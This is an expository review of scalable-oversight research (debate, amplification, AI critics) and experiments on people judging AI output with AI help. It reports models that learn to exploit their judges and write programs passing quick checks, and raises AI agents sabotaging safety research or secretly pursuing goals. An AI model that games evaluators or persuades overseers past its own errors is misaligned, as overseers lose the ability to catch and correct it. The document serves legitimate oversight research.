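Debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues call this an empirical matter and give several reasons to doubt it. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. They may also be bad at checking steps full of words they don't understand, which a debate about a thousand-page proof would require. And a debate needs evidence that neither side can fake, since arguing about a coin toss is useless if nobody ever shows the coin. The hospital's code is evidence of this kind, but a prediction of how nurses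 will use the software in two years is not, so the manager would have to judge which forecast sounds better.

### Whether judging is easier than producing

All three methods rely on evaluation being easier than production. Leike and his co-authors assume this about many tasks, not all. The main argument for it is that producing something good involves searching through many possibilities, while evaluating it doesn't. For example, a round trip that visits every point on a map exactly once can be very hard to find, but anyone can check a proposed route by following it. Computer scientists widely believe that many problems are like this, though nobody has proved it.

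*The Future of Facts* (2026) separates several claims that people group together. The claim about memory is that recognising a name on a list is easier than recalling it. Another claim concerns computation, as with the round trip, and a third concerns taste, where no objective measure exists. Evidence for one of these claims isn't automatically evidence for the others. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) adds that when the check is only an approximate judgment of quality, using it to choose among candidates improves the average result but doesn't guarantee a correct one.

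The hospital plan differs from the round trip because proving it good means ruling out every serious fault, which is itself a search. A critic can prove it bad by pointing to just one. Leike et al. describe problems of this form. The planner proposes a plan, an assistant searches for a fault, and the person checks only whether the alleged fault is real. Her part is easy, but the evaluation is only as good as the assistant's search, because if the assistant finds no fault, she can't tell whether the plan has one.

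They also acknowledge that their assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, because checking whether "yes" is right takes as much work as answering the question. They say checking becomes easier than answering again if the system must also explain its answer, because an explanation is usually easier to check than to write. That is plausible when the explanation includes every step. But Wen and colleagues' evaluators also had explanations, and they accepted about two thirds of the wrong ones after the model was trained with RLHF.

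Amplification and debate also require that the splitting or arguing end in questions a person can answer correctly. AI assistance lets people answer more questions than they could alone, but *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) notes that tools extend the limit of what people can verify without removing it.

### Disputed subquestions and shared mistakes

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) argue that this condition doesn't hold for some important tasks. The group includes Irving, who co-wrote the original paper on debate. They consider a proposal to have AI agents research how to make the next generation of AI safe, ending in an estimate of the probability that the new system is secretly pursuing its own goals. They argue that even if the agents don't sabotage the research, it could be convincing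 and wrong.

Their first objection is that amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate all assume that one person can judge each subquestion clearly and correctly. But someone assessing a new AI system will have to ask how far the results of an experiment on a specially trained test model apply to the real one. Experts disagree about this, and splitting up the larger question doesn't resolve the disagreement. The hospital has similar questions, such as whether a week's trial on copied records is a good guide to ordinary use.

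They also object to how the answers are combined. Suppose the hospital commissions ten AI-written safety reports on a plan that contains a serious fault, and each report has a 30 percent chance of missing it. If the misses are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 6 in a million. But suppose there is a 5 percent chance that all ten miss the fault because they rely on the same faulty assumption, such as that the test database includes old records. The chance that all ten miss it is then at least 5 percent, more than 8,000 times higher. A manager who treated the reports as independent would be far too confident, even if each report stated its own uncertainty correctly.

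This makes the ability to handle probabilities important again, though it rarely matters in ordinary RLHF. Human reviewers share biases, and copies of a model share training data and methods, so errors within each group tend to be correlated. Irving and colleagues recognized part of the problem in 2018, when they thought debate could combine several pieces of evidence if this was as simple as adding them, but weren't sure it could do so in general. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that no existing method solves the problem satisfactorily.

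According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), the benefit of combining human and AI judgments depends on their making different errors and on having some way to exploit the difference. An AI assistant can reduce that difference by persuading the person. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters who are given an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to it, which could cancel the benefit of involving a person. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that when AI checks AI, more work appears to have passed a check, but errors that the checker shares with the AI that produced the work go through.

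Bowkis and his co-authors concede that decomposition still helps as long as people find each subquestion easier to judge than the original, even if they don't always judge it correctly. How often this is true in AI safety research is, they say, an open question. They suggest that agents could condense a large body of research into a few new and more informative studies, leaving people fewer results to check and combine. They also suggest testing new methods on non-experts, using tasks that experts can mark. They think that training judges better and structuring their discussions might help too, but doubt that this would be enough.

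Their case rests on argument rather than measurements of how often such assessments go wrong, and it is strongest where a mistake can't be undone. They note that science has often recovered from bad judgments because later results exposed them, whereas an overconfident safety assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone notices the error. A hospital that keeps its old software running for a year can recover from many mistakes, so scalable oversight of its plan could be quite unreliable and still improve on managers reading what they can.

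### People as the source of values

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, 2025) argues that people still need to take part as AI systems do more of the checking, because the aim is to satisfy human values, and these keep changing. An AI system might become good at predicting what people want, but in a completely new situation somebody would still have to ask them. Humans are by definition more accurate than AI about human values, according to the paper.

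A reader objected in a published exchange that this assumption is convenient for easy problems but breaks down on hard ones. People give different answers in different settings, and may reject on reflection what they said a moment earlier. The reader proposed learning a notion of human values that is robust to such inconsistency. A committee that reviews an AI system's proposals is a physical system, so a good enough AI could predict its verdict, and the committee wouldn't need to meet if the prediction were accurate.

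Bridgers replied for the authors that they meant a value nobody holds isn't a human value, and an action no one would endorse even under the best conditions can't be in line with human values. They hadn't meant that people describe their values accurately. She also asked how anyone would know that predictions about the committee were accurate without consulting people.

Both sides accept that information about human values comes from people, however hard it is to extract. Bridgers has the stronger argument about prediction, at least until someone has tested the predictions against real verdicts in situations as new as those where the system will use them. But the reader's point about inconsistency still holds. Help with the facts can shape the values it is supposed to serve. If a manager has no settled view on how many hours of downtime a lower bill is worth, she may form one while reading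 the assistant's summary, and a different summary might have led her to a different view.

The argument also makes the managers authorities only on how much a lost allergy record matters, not on whether the code will lose one. Amplification combines both judgments in a single verdict, so a developer who sees only the verdict can't tell which part to trust.

### How this differs from asking better questions

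Scalable oversight includes query design. In amplification, the person chooses subquestions, and in debate, the two models choose which line of the plan she looks at. The hospital would still need local utility questions to learn how its managers weigh cost against downtime.

Scalable oversight, unlike query design, gives the evaluator new information and analysis before she answers. Asking a manager about one page at a time, with no help, is query design. It becomes scalable oversight if she also receives a reliable account of how the other 199 pages affect the records on that page. Choosing different logs to compare could not have corrected the supervisor who valued an empty log at 7.6, but she would value it at −2 if an assistant showed her that the installation had failed.

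An analyst who elicits preferences in the usual way has no stake in the answers. But in debate, the systems that choose what the manager sees have been trained to win her approval, and developers may have trained a single assistant partly on whether people liked its help. Someone then has to judge the help too. Debate gives an opponent a reason to expose misleading help, but this works only if the opponent notices the problem and the manager can follow the explanation.

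## Experiments on people who evaluate with AI help

If the hospital's managers approve the 200-page plan after an AI assistant explains it, the assistant may have helped them understand the plan or merely persuaded them to accept it. Their approval alone doesn't show which happened, so researchers test AI help on questions whose answers the researchers already know.

Researchers usually pick a task whose answers specialists or an answer key can verify, and recruit people who find it hard. Some work alone and others get help from a model that also makes mistakes. The researchers then compare how often people alone, the model alone, and people with the model answer correctly.

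Suppose people are right 60 percent of the time on their own and 75 percent with the model's help, while the model alone is right 80 percent of the time. The help has made people more accurate, but a developer would still get more accurate answers from the model alone. People improve on the model's answers only when they catch its mistakes, so the most useful figure is how often they are right when the model is wrong.

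### Critics, debaters and hidden passages

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues studied models that write critiques to help human reviewers. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT, a model that looks for bugs in other models' work. According to *Human-AI Complementarity*, CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people who worked with it did no better than it did alone.

Experiments on debate began at about the same time and gave mixed results. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) summarise them in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer questions about long texts. In 2023, Michael and colleagues got a better result by letting the debaters read a text that the judge couldn't see. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong models helped weaker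 judges in the same setup. When Kenton and colleagues tried debate without a hidden text, it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

Most of these studies compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the judges' errors in Michael and colleagues' consultancies to advisers who obscured the relevant evidence.

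A judge who can't see the text lacks information, but she could have answered the question herself by reading it. The experiments with hidden texts are a fair test of whether debate can reveal facts that one side wants to hide. They provide little evidence about whether debate helps a judge who has the whole text but can't understand it.

### Help with checking facts

*Human-AI Complementarity*, from Google DeepMind, compared many kinds of help on one task. People recruited online checked whether 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models were accurate, and they could search the web. Individual raters were right 75.1 percent of the time, the majority verdict of several raters 80.6 percent, and an AI fact-checker that also searched the web 87.7 percent.

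The fact-checker judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of verdicts that matched. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 percent or lower, it was right 60.5 percent of the time, while the raters' majority verdict was right 71.3 percent of the time. Using the raters' majority verdicts for these sentences and the fact-checker's for the rest gave an accuracy of 89.3 percent, higher than either alone. The researchers chose the 62 percent cut-off because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain would probably be a little smaller on new ones.

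They then gave nine groups different kinds of help, while a tenth group worked alone. Each group had about 72 people. The table compares some of the groups with unaided raters on the 280 difficult sentences.

| What raters saw | When the fact-checker was right | When the fact-checker was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results and quoted evidence | More accurate | No clear difference |
| Search results only | No clear difference | No clear difference |
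| Verdict and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Two full reports arguing for opposite verdicts | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Raters who saw the evidence, the reasoning and the verdict were right 86 percent of the time when the fact-checker was right. But they also followed it when it was wrong, even though the researchers had warned them that the verdict could be wrong. This is over-reliance, in which people do worse than they would have alone because they trust help that is wrong.

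Only the search results and quoted evidence improved accuracy overall, from 69.3 to 73.3 percent (p = 0.023). That is modest evidence, because a study that tests nine useless kinds of help has roughly a one in five chance of finding a result this strong by luck. But it is plausible that quotations help more than verdicts, because they give raters something to assess instead of a conclusion they can accept without checking.

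The two opposing reports resembled a debate with one turn each. They prevented over-reliance but didn't help, perhaps because raters ignored them.

In a later round, the researchers collected more ratings from people who saw only the evidence. Combining these ratings with the fact-checker's verdicts raised overall accuracy to 91.3 percent. But raters from earlier rounds could take part again, so some of this improvement may have come from practice. By the final round, unaided individual accuracy had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. Seeing the evidence no longer helped raters, and seeing everything, including the verdict and confidence, made them significantly less accurate than people who worked alone.

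The raters mainly lacked time, skill or motivation. They could search the web for information, and they could evidently understand the task, since they improved so much with practice. The AI help made up for what they lacked at first, but it added little once they were good at the job.

### Fewer corrections of the model's mistakes

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, a study from October 2026, covers a much wider range of tasks. Its 416 raters judged 3,957 items, including questions about whether an AI agent's plan was safe and whether a model was lying. The researchers took the most common answer among three raters as the human verdict.

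Some raters worked alone. Others saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet, each with a short reason. To discourage people from simply taking the model's favourite, the researchers put the answers in random order and hid the model's confidence. Converting the published percentages to a set of 1,000 items gives these figures:

| Items | People right, working alone | People right, with suggested answers |
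|---|---|---|
| 653 that Sonnet got right | 498 | 546 |
| 347 that Sonnet got wrong | 127 | 71 |
| All 1,000 | 625 | 617 |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but with suggestions, people agreed with 48 more of Sonnet's correct answers and corrected 56 fewer of its mistakes. The extra agreement doesn't help a developer who already has Sonnet's answers. If he could always tell whether Sonnet or the raters were right, he could get 780 items right by combining Sonnet's answers with those of the unaided raters, but only about 724 by combining them with those of the aided raters.

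In a third arrangement, Gemini split each question into smaller parts, filled in its own answers where it was confident, and left the rest to the rater. This raised overall accuracy from 62.5 to 64.5 percent, but raters corrected only 21.8 percent of Gemini's errors, down from 36.2 percent when they worked alone.

In one dataset, raters also missed more unsafe plans when they had help, and these mistakes could do the most harm. They recognised 89.7 percent of the unsafe plans unaided, 81.2 percent with suggested answers, and 84.9 percent with the split questions.

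Giving people alternative answers didn't protect them from Sonnet's mistakes. In one dataset about lying models, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right answer only 11 percent of the time. They didn't know which answer Sonnet preferred, so they weren't deferring to its ranking. Perhaps Sonnet gave more convincing reasons for its preferred answer, or perhaps people found the same wrong answer attractive.

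The researchers describe their comparisons as observational, so differences between the groups might explain some of the results. The models that gave the advice also couldn't search the web, while the versions used to count the models' errors could on two of the datasets. On those two, which make up nearly 40 percent of the items, raters may have seen advice that differed from the answers used in the error count. This could explain why suggestions lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on one of them. It is less likely to explain the missed unsafe plans, which came from another dataset.

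Benefiting from people's corrections is also hard, because somebody has to know when to prefer their answer to the model's. The researchers tried to decide this from the confidence of the model and the raters, in 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and kind of help. Even the best rule for each combination did on average 0.3 points worse than using either the model or the raters, whichever was better, for everything. The fact-checking study did better partly because its model's confidence was a good guide to when the model was wrong.

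On these tasks, some raters may have rushed and others lacked specialist or cultural knowledge. The study shows that AI help can hide a model's mistakes from people, but it doesn't separate these causes of error, so it doesn't show which people are most affected.

### Splitting questions into parts

Earlier in 2026, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tried similar kinds of help on 191 questions on which OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was least confident (*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*). They report results for the 122 questions they hadn't used to tune their methods.

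People who saw the model's two most likely answers were right 38.3 percent of the time, compared with 28.4 percent for people alone and 37.7 percent for the model. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly and by 5.3 points on questions it had got wrong, though the smaller rise could easily be chance.

Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but it doesn't meet the fact-checking study's definition, because when the model was wrong, people did no worse than they would have done alone. The help didn't make them better at catching mistakes, which is disappointing but less serious than making them worse.

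Their other method let the model split a question, answer the parts it was confident about and pass the rest to a person. The model then combined all the answers. This is a single round of the decomposition that amplification relies on, with the model choosing the subquestions. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 on questions that required web searches, but didn't rise on detecting deception.

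That last result arose from the subquestions the model produced. When a conversation was about gardening, the subquestions were about gardening. None addressed whether the AI system in the conversation was behaving suspiciously, so nobody answered that question. A manager who let an assistant divide up the hospital plan might likewise never learn that she should have asked about undated records.

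People and the model tended to miss different things. People were better at spotting social manipulation, for example, and the model at spotting technical threats. But combining the two on all the questions improved on the model alone by only 0.4 points, and Xu and colleagues say their study was far too small to detect an effect of that size.

Their raters were all laypeople, and experts might use help more critically. *EduPanel* (2026) tested this with 12 experts who scored teaching videos, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's scores and explanations. Their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73, and none of them got noticeably worse. However, the study had no comparison group that scored the videos twice without AI help, and the improvement was only 0.05 to 0.10 when measured against reference scores made without AI. The experts also agreed with one another more after seeing the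 AI system's scores, but this isn't evidence of better judgment, since people who see the same numbers tend to move towards them.

### Debates in front of human judges

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views on the subject and half were sceptics. They questioned either two copies of GPT-4o that argued for opposite answers or a single copy that argued for one answer.

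Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent after debates, but went from 61.4 to 60.0 percent after consultancy. Debate helped mainly because fewer judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Among judges with mainstream views, this happened in 8.6 percent of debates and 22.9 percent of consultancies. Among sceptics, the difference in final accuracy between the two methods was too small to distinguish from chance.

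Debate looks good here partly because the consultant was so unreliable. The published figures imply that judges were right 84 percent of the time when the consultant argued for the right answer and 37 percent of the time when it argued for the wrong one. If a consultant were right 90 percent of the time and judges responded to it in the same way, they would be right 0.9 × 84 + 0.1 × 37 = 79 percent of the time, which beats debate. The two methods would be equally accurate if the consultant were right about 70 percent of the time.

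Debate therefore protects well against a bad adviser, but it isn't always better than a good one. With advanced AI, developers may not know which kind they have, and they would care a lot about the cases where the adviser is wrong. So the comparison with consultancy is useful, though it doesn't show how debate compares with the help people would normally get.

The AI systems in this experiment had scientific sources, so the judges' disadvantage was partly a lack of information. The judges also had strong opinions, which many other experiments are designed to avoid.

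Carro and colleagues ran their experiment without hidden sources, so the debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, had to rely on their training. The judges were members of the public, and the topics were ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent (p = 0.028) in the condition closest to an ordinary debate and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent in the consultancy condition.

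This is weaker evidence for debate than the 16-point rise suggests. Each question had two options, so if people had forgotten their first answers and guessed, their accuracy would still have risen from 41 to about 50 percent. The percentages are consistent with 53 correct answers from 92 people, which gives a margin of error of about ten points either way. The final accuracy is therefore not clearly better than guessing, and the nine-point gap between the debate and consultancy groups could also be chance.

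Another group read debates before discussing them with other people. Their accuracy rose from 52.0 to 63.0 percent after the debate, although this wasn't significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Together with the COVID-19 experiment, these results make it fairly likely that debate helps laypeople somewhat. The discussion that followed did not raise accuracy further. Voting seemed to work better, with groups reaching 62.5 percent, or 65.3 percent when the votes of more confident judges counted for more.

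People were also more often right when they were confident. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61.3 percent of all answers after the debate were right, compared with 75 percent of answers given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. A developer could use only the confident answers, but would have to discard nearly three quarters of all answers.

Researchers often use weaker models in place of human judges because models are cheaper. Carro and colleagues' results are a reason not to do this. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

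*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) suggests one reason for such differences. In its experiments on code and logic, which used models as judges, debate helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. Some judges checked less once a critic joined in, and treated its objections as testimony. A single critique was about as useful as a debate with rebuttals. If the same is true of people, the hospital's managers could save a lot of time by reading one good critique instead of a full debate, but only an experiment with people could establish that.

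The original proposal for debate requires training the debaters to win over human judges, but in both experiments with human judges, the debaters were ordinary models that the researchers had only instructed to argue. Training could improve their arguments or teach them what people fall for, as seems to have happened when Wen and colleagues trained a model to write programs that pass quick checks. Carro and colleagues cite a study by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which training with a weaker AI judge made the model better at mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

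### Missing information and missing understanding

Carro and colleagues say their topics require expertise, but at least some of their questions concern facts that anybody could understand. One was whether an accident involving a supersonic aircraft in 2000 happened on a commercial flight or a test flight. Although they didn't hide a text from anyone, a judge who gets this question wrong is missing a fact, much like a judge who can't see the passage.

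Giving a judge a missing fact helps only if she can understand it. If a critic shows the hospital manager a line of code that she can't read, she has to rely on the critic's account of what the line does and on the other side's account of why the critic is wrong. Debate's success in experiments where the judge couldn't see a passage therefore doesn't show that it would work for her.

Xu and colleagues came closest to testing what happens when evaluators lack the understanding they need. Their questions included two sets of expert-level problems, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, which they say require specialist knowledge. Splitting the questions into parts raised accuracy by 18 points on Humanity's Last Exam but lowered it by 41.7 points on GPQA Diamond.

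Neither figure means much, because the samples were small. The researchers gave help only on the questions where the model was least confident, about 15 from each set, and the reported results use only some of those. A change of 41.7 points therefore amounts to a few questions. The results also contradict each other, so they are weak evidence on the case that matters most for advanced AI.

Some specialist can solve even these problems. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* says that its experiments don't establish what will happen with AI systems that surpass people. A larger experiment with expert-level questions could at least show whether AI help lets laypeople judge answers they couldn't judge alone, and whether it still does when the model has been trained to persuade them.

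### Auditing what people understand

All of these experiments measure whether people give the right answer. Someone who copies a correct suggestion scores as well as someone who understands the problem, so high accuracy with AI help doesn't show that people understood the problem. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes measuring understanding more directly at companies where AI does much of the research.

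An independent auditor would pick a piece of work, such as a completed experiment or a change to how a model is trained. At short notice, the people responsible would explain the work in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. They could use AI tools to find and display material but not to produce answers.

At least one person would have to show a thorough understanding of the design, the code and the research process. Familiarity with the results would be enough. Nobody would have to explain why the finished model behaves as it does, because often no one in the field can. If the group failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until the people responsible had learned what they were missing.

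Auditors wouldn't need to examine everything. If a share f of a company's projects would fail and auditors pick n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

Having a 99 percent chance of finding at least one project that would fail requires 17 audits if a quarter of projects would fail, and 90 audits if one in twenty would.

This assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognise only half, because the other failing groups give fluent but shallow explanations, the chance with 17 audits drops to about 90 percent. That is still high, so the sampling part of the proposal is fairly robust to missed failures.

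A more basic limit is that the auditors have to understand the work themselves. The proposal requires this and lets them use AI to prepare. If no expert can understand the work, the auditors could establish only that the people in charge cannot explain it, which would still be a good reason to stop.

Explaining a plan is also easier than finding its faults. An audit could expose people who approved the plan without understanding it, but the plan could still be unsafe even if everyone passed.

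No company has yet tried these audits, and the proposal describes its grading rules as immature. As one reason to think the audits are needed, it cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well afterwards. This suggests that AI can help someone finish a task but leave them less able to judge the next one.

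The proposal also measures how much reviewers comment on code in open-source AI projects. By mid-2026, the number of comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 percent of its early 2024 level for changes that showed signs of AI use, and to 46 percent for other changes. Some of the decline could be due to longer changes rather than less attention from reviewers. But it is consistent with what some researchers say about their own habits, including Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, whom the proposal quotes as writing, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

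### Whether companies use these methods

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* claims that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. If there are no undocumented cases either, all the evidence on assisted evaluation comes from research.

Companies don't publish everything about how they train their models, so a company might show its raters model-written critiques every day without saying so. The answer also depends on what counts as AI help. The same paper describes Anthropic as relying partly on automatic reviews of AI-written code, with people stepping in only in exceptional cases. Using AI to check AI's work in this way is different from using it to help a person reach her own judgment.

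Google DeepMind's published plans, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, include showing human raters critiques written by a model. The fact-checking experiments tested related forms of help on real Gemini answers. Neither the plans nor the experiments show that the company trains its models this way. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, its researchers say that people today provide input for training AI raters and judgments for evaluating them. If the AI help those people use hides the AI raters' mistakes, the evaluation will make the AI raters look better than they are.
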